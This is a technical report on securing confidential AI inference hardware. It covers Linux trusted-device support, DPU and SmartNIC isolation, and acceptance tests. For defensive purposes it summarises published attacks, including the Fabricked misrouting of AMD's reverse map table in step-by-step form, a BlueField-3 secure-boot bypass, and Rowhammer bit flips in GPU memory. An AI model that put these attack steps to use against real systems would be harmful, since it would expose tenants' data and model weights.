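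Staging buffers with their own encryption are less exposed. If a delayed packet leaves old ciphertext in the buffer, the receiver's counter no longer matches it and the authentication check fails. This protects the buffer's data but not unencrypted status signals, which an attacker might still delay.

### Linux and processor support at the end of 2026

Linux developers have divided trusted device assignment into four phases, which the Linux Plumbers Conference slides *Confidential Devices (TEE I/O)* list as device authentication and link encryption, locking and accepting, private memory access, and attestation. Private memory access requires changes to the hypervisor, IOMMU and device-assignment code, which have different maintainers. The slides mark this phase as needing negotiations between those maintainers.

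Linux 6.19 covers only the first phase, and only on AMD processors, through SEV-TIO, which extends SEV-SNP to devices. Williams describes its code for binding a device and passing on a CVM's requests as "skeleton support". That code alone doesn't let a CVM accept a GPU and share private memory with it.

| Platform | Merged in Linux 6.19 | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-TIO | Device authentication and link encryption | Kardashevskiy posted patches for locking and accepting devices in February 2026 |
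| Intel TDX Connect | The shared code only | Xu posted a second version of the link-encryption patches in March 2026, aimed at Linux 7.1 |
| Arm CCA | The shared code only | Kumar K.V's patches for locking, checking and accepting devices were still a request for comments in April 2026 |

Xu called the 7.1 target "quite aggressive". One part of the plan, a virtual device that will represent Intel's TSM in Linux, was accepted into a branch for Intel TDX work in June 2026 (Gao, 2026, *coco/tdx-host*). The device also serves other purposes, so its acceptance doesn't mean that link encryption works.

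Work on private memory access began earlier but required more components. In 2025, Xu's *Host side (KVM/VFIO/IOMMUFD) support for TDISP using TSM* proposed host support for the whole life cycle of a trusted device, and Kumar K.V's *ARM CCA Device Assignment support* proposed similar changes for Arm. Both were requests for comments, which developers use to discuss a design before asking anyone to merge it.

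The shared code is a better indication of progress than these proposals. Up to Linux 7.2-rc5, the kernel's commit log for that code shows no change after November 2025 and no commit that adds the CVM's lock and accept operations. The kernel has since reached 7.4-rc1, so an engineer should check the same log in the version the company plans to install. A chip maker's own branch may support more than the standard kernel.

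#### Hardware for the full path

No manufacturer seems to have published a combination of processor, device and standard Linux kernel on which all five steps work. Kardashevskiy mentions test devices for his AMD patches but doesn't name them. The AMD EPYC 9005 and Intel Xeon 6 processors have the link encryption that the path needs. Blackwell GPUs could be the device at the other end, but Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's driver 590 still used staging buffers on them.

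The company should therefore build its first production system with staging buffers. It can still prepare for TDISP by putting all transfers behind one small interface in the application, with functions to send data, receive data and report a failed device. Replacing the staging buffers later would then leave most of the application unchanged.

#### A risk when changing paths

Switching to TDISP can expose data if only part of the software changes. Linux normally forces a CVM's device traffic through SWIOTLB, its general mechanism for staging buffers. Kardashevskiy's patches turn this off for devices that use TDISP. Otherwise, Linux could keep copying data to shared memory even after the CVM had accepted the device.

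Using a buffer that the host can read would be safe if the driver still encrypted the data itself. But if the company had removed the driver's encryption because IDE now encrypts the link, Linux would put plaintext weights in that buffer, and the application would still get correct answers. The engineer should therefore keep software encryption on until a test with dummy weights shows that the GPU reads private memory directly and that no plaintext copy appears in shared memory.

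## Replacing simulated isolation in DPUs and SmartNICs

The simulated DPU in the example prototype is an ordinary process. Other prototypes use a container and a virtual switch, a program that forwards packets between virtual machines. In both cases one engineer administers the DPU, the host and the CVM, so the prototype works even if nobody has decided who should trust the DPU. On a rented server, the provider normally administers the DPU, and the company must decide who should trust it before deciding where encryption should end.

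### Who trusts the DPU

| Who trusts the DPU | What the DPU handles | How it helps the tenant | How it can harm the tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tenant and the operator | Plaintext prompts, because the users' encryption ends on the card | It encrypts and filters traffic without using the CVM's processor time | Anyone who controls the card's software can read or change the prompts |
| Only the operator | Ciphertext | It keeps other customers off the tenant's network | It can drop or delay traffic, and can see its size, timing and destination |
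| Nobody | Ciphertext | It carries packets | It can do the same harm, and the operator needs another way to keep customers apart |

Cloud operators often trust a DPU because the host can't change its rules. *SADRA* (2026), an access-control design for data centres that pool memory and other resources, gives AWS Nitro and NVIDIA BlueField as deployed examples. Every remote request passes through the card, which checks it against its rules. Even when a customer rents a whole server and controls its operating system, the cloud operator can still stop that customer from reaching other customers' networks.

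In the example, the company's provider controls the host and can also log in to the DPU, so a check that the host can't bypass doesn't protect the company from the provider. The company's threat model should therefore also give the host adversary control of the DPU's software.

How much traffic this software receives depends on the DPU's mode. *SkimROOT* (2025), a system for filtering physics data, used a BlueField-3 DPU, which runs Ubuntu Linux on 16 Arm cores. In embedded mode, the DPU handles all traffic to and from the host and can modify packets, while in separated host mode, traffic can reach the host without going through the DPU.

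If the company doesn't trust the DPU, the users' encryption has to end inside the CVM, whether or not the operator trusts the DPU. A hostile DPU can then disrupt the service and observe traffic patterns, but it can't read the prompts.

### What separates the parties on a card

A DPU has to keep its own software separate from the host, and each tenant separate from the others. If tenants run programs on the card, it also has to protect those programs from one another and from the operator.

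Secure boot controls which software starts. NVIDIA explains that, on BlueField cards that support it, code in read-only memory checks a public key against a hash stored in fuses. Each boot stage then verifies the next before running it. A later check, UEFI Secure Boot, covers boot loaders and important operating system files. It is available on BlueField-2 and newer cards, according to NVIDIA's *Secure Boot*. An engineer still has to check that secure boot is on, because the set-up procedure in NVIDIA's *DPU Mode Installation* includes an optional step that disables it.

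The administrator must also restrict host access during set-up, because NVIDIA ships BlueField cards configured to trust the host. This means disabling the host's use of RShim, an interface that can reach the card's console and install its software, and then switching the card to "zero-trust" mode. The name can mislead a tenant, because the mode stops the card from trusting the host but doesn't protect the tenant from whoever administers the card.

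Memory separation matters when several programs share the card's cores and accelerators. Zhou, Wilkening and colleagues (2024), in *SmartNIC Security Isolation in the Cloud with S-NIC*, describe BlueField as having the best isolation of any commercial SmartNIC they knew of. BlueField uses Arm's TrustZone, which divides memory into a normal part and a secure part. Ordinary software can't read secure memory, directly or through a device's DMA. Secure software can also reserve an accelerator for itself. But the secure side's operating system can read everything, so a tenant's program has no protection if that operating system is malicious or compromised.

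Zhou and colleagues explain that programs on a SmartNIC commonly install an encryption key by writing it to an accelerator's registers. Software that can write to those registers could replace the key with one it knows, even if the hardware doesn't let anyone read the original. NVIDIA says its ConnectX-9 network card accelerates two network encryption protocols, IPsec and PSP, but doesn't say in its description of the card where the keys are stored.

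Tenants also share the card's hardware switch. *Towards Simple Models of Complex SmartNICs* (2026) notes that BlueField-3 uses the same flow tables for forwarding, tenant isolation, access rules and traffic measurement. Filling the tables for one purpose affects the others. A virtual switch in a prototype usually has far more room, so the engineer may never see what happens when an isolation rule doesn't fit.

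| Mechanism | What a container or virtual switch can reproduce | What it can't reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | The order of the checks and the refusal of a bad signature | A key hash in fuses that the host can't change |
| Restrictions on host access | The refusal of a forbidden command | A separate processor, since the host's administrator can enter any container |
| Memory separation | Separate memory for ordinary processes | Accelerators that read the card's memory by themselves |
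| Storage of network keys | The real encryption protocol | Registers or protected storage outside the host's reach |
| Separation of tenants' traffic | The rules for which packets go where | The real table's capacity and its protection from the host |

### Published attacks on SmartNICs

Zhou and colleagues tested two older SmartNICs that let customers run their own packet-processing programs. In one experiment on a Marvell LiquidIO card, they ran a network address translation program on one core and a malicious program on another. The malicious program searched the shared memory allocator's records, found the other program's packets and corrupted their headers. They used the same approach to steal another program's packet inspection rules, from which an attacker could learn what threats that program looks for.

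Both LiquidIO attacks relied on a mode in which every program can access all of the card's physical memory. The card also has a mode that can deny this access, so these results apply to a particular configuration. Even in the stricter mode, programs can't protect themselves from the card's operating system.

A program that repeatedly updated one value in memory overloaded the internal bus on a Netronome Agilio card. The card crashed and needed a power cycle. Programs on Agilio cards also share encryption accelerators, and Zhou and colleagues point out that one program can use the resulting delays to tell whether another is encrypting data.

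Zhou and colleagues had no BlueField card, so they based their criticism of it on its documented design. *A Comprehensive Survey on SmartNICs* (2024) describes the same attacks but cites Zhou and colleagues as the source, so it isn't separate evidence.

#### BlueField in 2026

Lyakhov and Michael, two researchers at the security company Eclypsium, provided stronger evidence about BlueField in *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*. They bypassed UEFI Secure Boot on a BlueField-3 and built what they call the first known DPU bootkit (malicious code that runs before the operating system). They then used the DPU to launch a DMA attack on the host. They don't say in the talk's abstract what access an attacker needs first or whether NVIDIA has fixed the flaw.

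The attack undermines the host's protection when an operator relies on the DPU to guard it. The abstract doesn't mention CVMs. A CVM's private memory should remain inaccessible to a device that the CVM hasn't accepted, as with `disk0` in the earlier example. The staging buffers would be exposed, but they hold ciphertext.

Flaws in the card's firmware may also let one customer attack another. A provider can divide a network card into virtual functions and assign one to each virtual machine. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23351* (2026) describes a flaw in NVIDIA's ConnectX and BlueField cards that lets a user with access to a virtual function write outside the intended memory, and possibly run code on the card. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates its severity 9.0 out of 10. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-23350* (2026) describes a second flaw in the same terms and with the same score, and lists the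 main BlueField firmware line as vulnerable before version 46.3008.

NVIDIA published both flaws on 1 July 2026. AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) lists further patches from 28 July, with minimum versions that vary by release. Cyber Security News describes another BlueField flaw that a virtual machine user with few privileges could trigger with a crafted message.

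These notices describe what an attacker could do, but none demonstrates an attack. They are still a good reason for the company to keep plaintext off the card. If a neighbouring customer took over the DPU, the operator's isolation rules would no longer protect anyone on that server, but prompts encrypted for the CVM would stay secret.

#### Interference between programs

Programs can also affect one another without breaking any access rule. In *Communication Offloading on SmartNIC DPUs* (2026), competing memory traffic on a BlueField-3 reduced the performance of offloaded communication by 17%. *OSMOSIS* (Khalilov, Chrapek and colleagues, 2023) found that existing SmartNICs that process packets in transit lacked performance isolation between tenants. Such slowdowns show that programs share a resource, but demonstrating an attack would also require showing that the delays reveal something secret.

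### Network transfers straight into GPU memory

When a model spans several servers, GPUDirect RDMA lets the network card on one server read from a GPU's memory over PCI Express (NVIDIA, 2025). The card on the receiving server writes the data into another GPU's memory, and neither CPU copies it.

This conflicts with the H100's protections, which block other devices from accessing the CPR and encrypt the data that leaves it. A network card that fetched the encrypted data couldn't decrypt it, and neither could the GPU on the other server.

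With confidential mode on, a transfer between two servers therefore has to go through both CVMs:

1. The sending GPU encrypts the data and puts it in a staging buffer.
2. The CVM on that server decrypts it into private memory, then encrypts it for the other CVM.
3. The network cards and any DPUs carry the ciphertext.
4. The receiving CVM decrypts the data, then encrypts it for its own GPU and puts it in a staging buffer.
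5. The receiving GPU decrypts it.

The data is plaintext only in the GPUs and the CVMs' private memory, but each CVM has to process it twice. A BlueField-3 can carry 400 gigabits, or 50 GB, per second. If each core encrypts at Yang and colleagues' peak of 3.36 GB per second and decrypts just as fast, each server would need about 2 × 50 / 3.36, or 30, cores to keep the link full in one direction.

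Encrypting on the network card would take that work off the CPU, but the card would have to receive plaintext. The table compares the options, including a possible future path that protects the PCI Express link with Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE).

| Path | Between GPU and network card | Inside the network card | On the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through both CVMs, with software encryption | Ciphertext, apart from the copy in the CVM's private memory | Ciphertext | Ciphertext |
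| GPUDirect RDMA alone | Plaintext | Plaintext | Plaintext |
| GPUDirect RDMA with IPsec or PSP on the card | Plaintext | Plaintext before encryption | Ciphertext |
| The same with IDE on the link | Ciphertext | Plaintext between the two kinds of encryption | Ciphertext |

IDE would therefore protect the wires but leave the network card in the TCB. The company could keep the card out of the TCB only if the two GPUs shared a key and encrypted the data themselves.

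NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes still ruled out direct transfers in confidential mode, a restriction that goes back to at least driver 550. According to the notes for that version, the driver returns zero for `cudaDevAttrGPUDirectRDMASupported`, the attribute programs read to check whether direct transfers are available. The engineer can make the simulated GPU return zero too, then check that the application switches to the slower path and still encrypts the data. The release notes for the installed driver will show whether the restriction still applies.

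### NVIDIA's claims for BlueField-4 and ASTRA

BlueField-4, part of the Vera Rubin platform, combines a 64-core version of NVIDIA's Grace processor with a ConnectX-9 network card. NVIDIA says BlueField-4 can encrypt network traffic at 800 gigabits per second, twice the rate of BlueField-3.

NVIDIA also introduced ASTRA (Advanced Secure Trusted Resource Architecture) with this card. The company says ASTRA creates a trust domain within each compute tray, the unit of the rack that holds the processors and GPUs. ASTRA is meant to let builders of AI infrastructure set up and isolate systems from a single control point. According to NVIDIA, BlueField separates the control, data and management functions from tenants' workloads and operates independently of host software.

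These claims are about protecting the operator's infrastructure from tenants, and tenants from one another. In its description, NVIDIA doesn't claim that ASTRA hides a tenant's data from the operator. The rack's confidential computing is a separate feature, and StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* (2026) doesn't list the DPU among the parts that feature covers. NVIDIA's standard Grace CPU lacks confidential computing, so the version inside BlueField-4 may not offer a TEE.

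BlueField-4 may also handle sensitive data that earlier DPUs didn't. NVIDIA plans to use it for shared storage of KV caches. Since these are computed from users' prompts, the company would have to encrypt them before they left the protected environment. NVIDIA advertises AES-XTS encryption on the card, but the card would need the key. AES-XTS also has no authentication tag, so by itself it wouldn't detect a changed block.

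The independent evidence is limited. StorageReview's article repeats NVIDIA's claims without a security test. *Communication Offloading on SmartNIC DPUs* includes tests on a Grace system, but they measure speed. Lyakhov and Michael attacked BlueField-3, so their result doesn't show whether BlueField-4 has the same weakness. It is still a good reason for an operator to ask for a test of secure boot before relying on ASTRA as the single control point.

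### Attested firmware and a TEE for tenant data

NVIDIA says that ConnectX-9 supports secure boot, firmware authentication and device attestation. But even approved firmware may give the operator full access to the traffic. For example, the provider could log in to a correctly attested DPU and start an ordinary packet-capture program. An attestation report that covers only the boot firmware would not reveal this.

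A TEE for tenant data would also have to keep the operator's software out while the tenant's program runs. Zhou and colleagues' proposed design, S-NIC, shows what this involves:

1. The card's operating system loads the tenant's program and asks the hardware to assign it certain cores, memory and accelerators.
2. The hardware checks that no other program owns them. It then closes that memory to the operating system and to other programs.
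3. It reserves cache space and time on the internal bus, so that other programs can't learn anything from delays.
4. It hashes the program's initial state and the rules that select its packets, and can sign the hash for a remote verifier.
5. When the program ends, the hardware wipes its memory, registers and cache before anyone else can use them.

The operating system could request the wrong resources in step 1, but the signed hash would reveal this to the tenant. Zhou and colleagues used hardware simulations to estimate that the design would reduce throughput by less than 1.7% and increase chip area by up to 8.89%. As with Graviton, a manufacturer would have to build the new circuits before anyone could test whether they keep the operator out.

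S-NIC's memory rules don't suit a SmartNIC that processes packets in an FPGA. On such a card, the operator controls a "shell" of circuits that carries all data to and from the tenant's part of the FPGA. In *SNO*, Liao, Wu and colleagues (2025) propose encrypting and authenticating everything that passes between the two. In tests with an FPGA prototype and circuit simulation, this added 7.7–143.2% to the latency of five programs, but never more than 96 nanoseconds. They wrote that S-NIC was the only earlier SmartNIC TEE they knew of.

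Giantsidi, Pritzi and colleagues (2025) designed a trusted network card with a narrower purpose. The card, which has a small, formally verified root of trust, lets servers authenticate one another's messages and prevents a server from sending conflicting versions to different recipients. This helps servers agree on a result when they don't trust each other, but the card doesn't provide a private place to process prompts.

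### Checks before relying on a DPU

The company can leave the DPU outside the protected path if all encryption ends in the CVM. To confirm this, the engineer can put a unique phrase in a dummy prompt, record all traffic on the DPU and search the recording for the phrase, including in storage traffic and any KV caches. The engineer should then change one byte of an encrypted prompt on the DPU and check that the CVM rejects it.

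If the DPU has to handle plaintext or keys, the company should run these checks first:

1. **Administrators.** List everyone who can log in to the DPU or its management controller, or install software on it. If the list includes the provider and the company doesn't trust the provider, the DPU can't be part of the protected path.
2. **Boot.** Confirm that the card has a fused key hash and that UEFI Secure Boot is on. The command for the second check, `mokutil --sb-state`, runs on the DPU itself, so a bootkit could falsify the answer. The company also needs a signed report that it verifies elsewhere.
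3. **Coverage of the report.** Change the DPU's operating system, its switching rules and its encryption software one at a time. Each change should alter the report or cause the card to refuse the software.
4. **Host access.** From the host, try to use RShim, log in over the network and change the firmware settings. All three should fail. Repeat the attempts after every update, in case the update restored the original settings.
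5. **Firmware versions.** Compare each component with the minimum version for its own release line, including the fixes of July 2026. Ask NVIDIA which version, if any, fixes the secure boot bypass.
6. **Other tenants.** Find out who else has a virtual function on the card. On a test server, fill the flow tables and then add an isolation rule. If the rule doesn't fit, the card should block the traffic.
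7. **Keys.** Find out where the card stores network keys and which software can replace them. Reset the card during a session and check that it can't decrypt old traffic afterwards.
8. **Access to the CVM.** Use the DPU to attempt a DMA read of a dummy secret in the CVM's private memory. The DPU should never receive the plaintext, even if the card passed every other check.

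## Testing whether the hardware enforces what it reports

Even after the company installs the real CPU, GPU and network card, much of its evidence of protection still consists of messages, such as a "secure" status bit or a signed attestation report. A message shows only that a component reached the point in its program where it sends that message. Williams designed the Linux devsec sample to report a "secure" status without encrypting anything. Production hardware can end up in a similar state by mistake, as an attack on AMD's processors showed in April 2026. To learn whether the hardware enforces a rule, somebody has to attempt the forbidden action and check whether it fails.

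### Fabricked

AMD SEV-SNP records who may use each 4 KB page of memory in a reverse map table (RMP), and the hardware checks this table to decide whether to allow an access. The table is in main memory, so some of its entries protect its own pages. A separate security processor running firmware signed by AMD fills in the table when SEV-SNP starts.

Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, found a way to stop those entries from reaching memory. Their attacker is a host adversary who controls the hypervisor and boot firmware, both of which AMD's threat model treats as untrusted. The attack uses the Infinity Fabric, the network inside the processor that carries requests between the cores, memory and devices:

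1. When the server starts, the security processor sets the fabric's routes to memory, which the host can't change. It then lets a CPU core run the boot firmware.
2. The boot firmware sets the routes to devices. It should then ask the security processor to lock them, but the attacker's version never asks.
3. The hypervisor changes one device route so that it covers the addresses of the RMP.
4. The hypervisor tells the security processor to start SEV-SNP. The security processor writes the table's initial entries, but the fabric treats these writes as device traffic. No device answers at that address, so the fabric discards them.
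5. The security processor reports success. The table still contains whatever the hypervisor put there beforehand.

The hypervisor can therefore leave the table's own pages writable and change any entry later. The researchers used this to turn on debug mode in a CVM that had already passed attestation. In debug mode, the host can ask the security processor to decrypt the CVM's memory. The debug setting is in an encrypted page, so they overwrote the setting with different ciphertexts until the right bit flipped. Each try had a 50% chance of success. Over 1,006 runs, the attack took an average of 1.97 tries and 1.59 milliseconds.

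They also gave an altered CVM the stored measurement of an approved one, and every time the security processor returned an attestation report with the approved measurement. The company's key-release service would have accepted it, because the report's signature, nonce and hash were all correct. Unlike TEE.fail, the attack did not require stealing a key.

#### Affected processors and the fix

Schlüter and colleagues tested one processor, an EPYC 9135 from AMD's Zen 5 generation. They had no suitable motherboard for older generations, and they avoided rented cloud servers because faulty firmware could have disabled the machines. AMD describes the flaw as affecting "some Zen 5-based products", but its notice also lists fixes for Zen 3 and Zen 4 processors. It is safer for a buyer to assume that all the families in the table need the update.

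| Processor family | Release date of the fix | Minimum SEV-SNP firmware level in the attestation report |
|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 (Zen 3) | 2 December 2025 | 0x1D, together with mitigation bit 4 |
| EPYC 8004 and 9004 (Zen 4) | 15 December 2025 | 0x1C |
| EPYC 9005 (Zen 5) | 26 November 2025 | 0x5 |

AMD attributes the flaw to its security processor's firmware, which did not check that the lock was on. Schlüter and colleagues propose that the security processor check or set the lock before starting SEV-SNP. It should then rebuild its own map of memory, because the boot firmware could have set a bad route before the lock took effect.

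They identify a second cause. The fabric applies device routes before memory routes for requests from the security processor, but not for the CPU cores' requests to memory. They could not determine whether this is a hardware bug, and AMD's notice does not mention it.

Other attacks have targeted the same stage or the same routing. Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020* describes a flaw from October 2025 that let an administrator write to the RMP while SEV-SNP was starting. In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) changed the addresses of devices inside the processor to misdirect the security processor's writes. The company should therefore repeat its tests after every firmware update.

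#### Why a correct model of the table would pass

A software model of the RMP might start like this:

```
start_snp():
    for each page that holds the table:
        rmp[page] = HOST_MAY_NOT_WRITE
    return SUCCESS
```

In an ordinary program, assigning a value to `rmp[page]` changes that entry, so the table is correct whenever the function returns `SUCCESS`. The model would also reject a host's attempt to write to the table or turn on debug mode. It would pass every test of the table's rules, but the failure on the chip was in delivering a write rather than in those rules, and the model does not simulate write delivery.

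An engineer could add the fabric to the model, but following AMD's documentation would have led them to model it incorrectly. Schlüter and colleagues found the actual order of the routing rules by experiment. Formal methods have a similar limit here. *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface* (2024) covers the interface that software uses, but this flaw was in the chip beneath it.

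The security processor could probably have caught the problem by reading the table back after writing it. Reads from an address where no device responds return all ones, which would not match the entries the processor had just written.

### Acceptance tests for the real hardware

Most of these tests require control of the host, so the company can't run them from inside a rented CVM. It needs a server with the same processor, GPU and firmware as the provider's machines, either its own or a rented one on which it can install the hypervisor. A pass is evidence about that hardware and firmware, but not about how the provider has configured its servers.

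The dummy weights should contain a long random marker that the tester can search for. Each test also needs a control with the protection off. For example, before checking that the host can't read the marker in a CVM, the tester should read it from an ordinary virtual machine in the same way. Otherwise, a tool that reads the wrong address will appear to show that the protection works.

| Test | What the tester does | Expected result | What an unexpected result means |
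|---|---|---|---|
| Host access to the CVM | Reads the marker's page from the host, then tries to overwrite it | No plaintext, and the CVM's copy is unchanged | Plaintext means the page is not private. A changed copy means the processor is not protecting its integrity |
| Host access to the GPU | Reads the GPU's protected memory over PCI Express | An error or a fixed pattern | The marker appears because the firewall is off or the software put the weights outside the protected region |
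| Altered transfer | Changes one byte of ciphertext in the staging buffer | The transfer fails | If the GPU accepts wrong data, it is not authenticating transfers. If the data is still correct, the tester probably changed the wrong byte |
| Replayed transfer | Puts an earlier block of ciphertext back in the buffer | The transfer fails | The receiver is trusting the sender's counter, or has reused a key and counter value |
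| Forbidden DMA | Uses a device that the CVM has not accepted to read and write the marker's page | No plaintext, and no change to the page | The processor's checks on device access are off or faulty |
| Old firmware | Starts the server with firmware below the company's minimum version | The server refuses it, or the report shows the old version and the service withholds the key | If the service releases the key, its policy is wrong. If the report shows a newer version than the one installed, no report from that platform is reliable |
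| Debug mode | Requests the key from a CVM and a GPU in debug mode, then asks the processor to decrypt a page of a production CVM | The service and the processor both refuse | A released key is a policy error. A decrypted page means the host can read the whole CVM |
| Reset and reassignment | Stops the CVM during a job, gives the GPU to another virtual machine and searches its memory | No marker, and the old session no longer works | The GPU did not wipe its memory or delete its keys |

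The company is responsible for correcting a policy error. If the hardware itself allows a forbidden action, and the control shows that the test was sound, the company should withhold the real weights and report the result to the manufacturer.

**Host access.** Ciphertext counts as a pass in the first test, but Schlüter and colleagues cite attacks that used visible ciphertext to recover neural network weights and users' inputs. Newer AMD processors have a feature called ciphertext hiding, according to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026). If the company relies on that feature, the host shouldn't receive even the ciphertext.

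The tester should also check that permitted DMA writes arrive. AMD (2026) disclosed a flaw that could let a host cause faults and selectively drop a CVM's DMA writes. A test that only attempts forbidden writes would miss this flaw. To detect it, the tester can have an approved device write numbered blocks while the host causes faults, then check for missing blocks.

Some servers refuse to install older firmware. This is a good result, but it leaves the service's policy untested. The tester can check the policy by setting the service's minimum firmware version above the installed one and confirming that the service withholds the key. On an EPYC 7003, the service must check the mitigation bit as well as the version number.

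A correct version number in a report may not prove which firmware these processors are running. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* presents a software-only attack that extracts the root seed from which the attestation keys of Milan, the EPYC 7003 generation, are derived. Someone with that seed could presumably sign a report for firmware that the server isn't running. The company should ask AMD about the status of this attack before accepting such a processor.

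To test debug mode, the tester should send the decryption request after the CVM has passed attestation and repeat it later, because Fabricked turned on debug mode after attestation, when the CVM had no way to detect the change.

Reset tests should include a crash and a sudden power loss, since a wipe that runs only during a normal shutdown would pass a test limited to normal shutdowns. Searching for the marker before the reset confirms that the search can find it.

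#### Testing the steps that the host can skip

In early 2025, an EPYC 9135 with ordinary boot firmware would probably have passed these tests despite being vulnerable, because the firmware would have locked the routes. Tests run on such a host can miss flaws that show up only when the host is malicious.

The tester can look for such flaws by leaving out each set-up step that the host should perform. SEV-SNP should then either refuse to start or show the problem in the attestation report. If the server starts normally and produces a clean report, the hardware is relying on a step that the host adversary can skip.

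Leaving out one step at a time may not be enough to test whether the hardware enforces each step. When Schlüter and colleagues omitted only the request to lock the routes, the server restarted before loading the operating system, but when they also omitted the message that boot had finished, it started normally. A tester who had tried only the first omission might have concluded that the processor enforced the lock. The researchers list 11 messages between one firmware module and the security processor, which would make 55 pairs to test.

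This requires a motherboard that accepts modified boot firmware and someone who can make the modifications. Many boards accept only firmware signed by their manufacturer, but SEV-SNP does not depend on that check, and the provider may have its own boards. A team without this skill can still change the relevant boot settings, for example by turning off the IOMMU, and see whether a CVM starts.

Schlüter and colleagues could not run similar experiments on Intel TDX because Intel does not document how its processors check the routing. They note that a review by Google's Project Zero found no weakness against malicious boot firmware but criticised the lack of specifications and source code. That finding is some evidence in Intel's favour, but outsiders have had less opportunity to find a flaw.

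### Bit flips in GPU memory

Some failures involve only permitted requests, so a firewall has nothing to block. In a Rowhammer attack, for example, the attacker's program repeatedly opens a row of memory cells that it is allowed to use. This drains electrical charge from neighbouring rows and flips bits there.

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) produced the first Rowhammer bit flips in GPU memory, on an NVIDIA A6000. In one experiment, a single flip in another user's model reduced its accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stopped the attack. TechSpot reported that NVIDIA advised users to turn on ECC, including on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs (*Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*). The Next Web notes that this advice was correct for the attacks known at the time (*GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against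 Rowhammer*).

#### Results by card

The memory in these GPUs has a defence that looks for frequently opened rows and refreshes their neighbours. Earlier GPU attacks diverted it with decoy rows but spent as much effort on the decoys as on the rows used for the attack. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) found a pattern that opens the attack rows up to 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer did. They tested four memory banks on each of four cards, first with ECC off.

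| Card | GPUHammer flips | GPUThor flips | GPUThor flips per GB | Double flips within 16 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 72,768 | 13 |
| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 75,024 | 15 |
| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 377,552 | 306 |
| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 114,488 | 53 |

The paper's headline figure is up to 23,500 times as many bit flips per GB as before, but this compares the A5000 with an older result from an A6000. When both attacks are run on the same card, the increase is 143 times on the A5000 and 2,602 times on the A6000. That is still enough to make clusters of flips common, which matters because ECC handles isolated flips well.

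#### With error correction on

On these cards, ECC should correct one flipped bit in a small block and detect two. Three flips can look like a single flip somewhere else, so the code "corrects" a fourth bit and reports no serious error. NVIDIA does not publish its scheme, but Lin and colleagues infer that eight check bits protect each 16 bytes of data. The real scheme may be more complicated, because a standard code that corrects every single flip and detects every double flip would need nine.

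The researchers could turn on ECC only on their own A6000, because the cloud provider that supplied the other cards didn't offer the option. In four banks, they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't correct, about one per hour of hammering. They also caused one silent corruption. Each uncorrectable error made the GPU unusable until it was reset.

ECC also failed to stop an attacker from taking over the host. After an uncorrectable error, GPU programs kept running for about 10 milliseconds and could use the corrupted data. The researchers used this window to gain administrator rights on a host with its IOMMU off, and 26 of the 94 errors were in suitable positions for this. The silent corruption worked even with the IOMMU on. Finding suitable flips took about four days, and the final stage of the attack took less than two minutes.

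#### What this means for a confidential GPU

All four cards are workstation GPUs from the Ampere generation with GDDR6 memory, and none was in confidential mode. Lin and colleagues found no flips on seven other types of card, including the L4, the L40 and the A30, a data-centre GPU with stacked memory (HBM). They tested only 1 GB on each and say that those cards may need a different pattern. They list no results for an H100 or any Blackwell GPU, so their work doesn't show whether the company's GPU is vulnerable.

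The attacker must also be able to run programs on the GPU. In confidential mode, the driver in the CVM controls the GPU, so the host adversary has no obvious way to do this. The risk is greater if the company lets its own customers run code on a shared GPU. The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell would be an obvious card to test next, because it supports confidential mode and has its memory outside the GPU's package.

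In the simulated GPU, memory is an array that changes only when a program writes to it. Reading one element a million times leaves the others unchanged, because the simulation does not model the electrical charge that real memory cells can lose. On the real cards, bits flipped after as few as 12,300 activations of a row. A tester could flip bits in the array on purpose, as Schreyer did for CHERI, and learn how a wrong bit affects the model's answers, but not how often to expect one. The A4500 and A5000 use the same type of GPU chip, yet the A5000 had five times as many flips per GB, so only measurements on the actual card can give a rate.

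An ordinary team can still confirm that ECC is on and monitor its error counts. CyberInsider (2026) reports that NVIDIA updated its guidance in August, so the team should follow that version. Lin and colleagues warn that the count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand and that silent corruption doesn't cause the GPU to replace faulty rows. The team can also periodically hash the weights in GPU memory and compare the result with the original hash. This would detect altered weights but not an attack on the GPU's page tables.

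### Tests that need a specialist laboratory

| Test | What it can reveal | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Attaching an interposer to a memory or PCI Express bus | Secrets in the traffic, or altered data that the receiver accepts | University hardware-security groups and manufacturers |
| Measuring power use or disturbing the voltage | A key that affects power use, or a check that a fault can skip | The same groups and commercial security laboratories |
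| Opening and imaging the chip | Differences from the design, or secrets stored in fuses | The chip maker and a few laboratories with electron microscopes |

The equipment can be cheap, as TEE.fail's interposer was, but using it takes experience. If a beginner attaches a probe and recovers nothing, the most likely explanation may be a poor connection. A company that needs this evidence should commission tests from a laboratory or look for published results on the same processor and memory. The laboratory's report should name the exact chip, the firmware version and the attacks attempted.

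### What the vendor's threat model leaves to the buyer

A manufacturer doesn't have to fix a weakness demonstrated in a laboratory if its threat model excludes the attack. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* responds to research showing that someone with access to the motherboard could compromise the secrecy and integrity of a confidential virtual machine. AMD plans no fix for this attack or for TEE.fail. The company using the provider's servers could ask for an independent audit of who can open them.

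AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a physical attack that could let an attacker run their own code on the security processor. AMD says the attack is outside its threat model, but it has released fixes and added a bit to the platform information that shows whether a server has them. The company's service requires that bit only if someone adds it to the policy.

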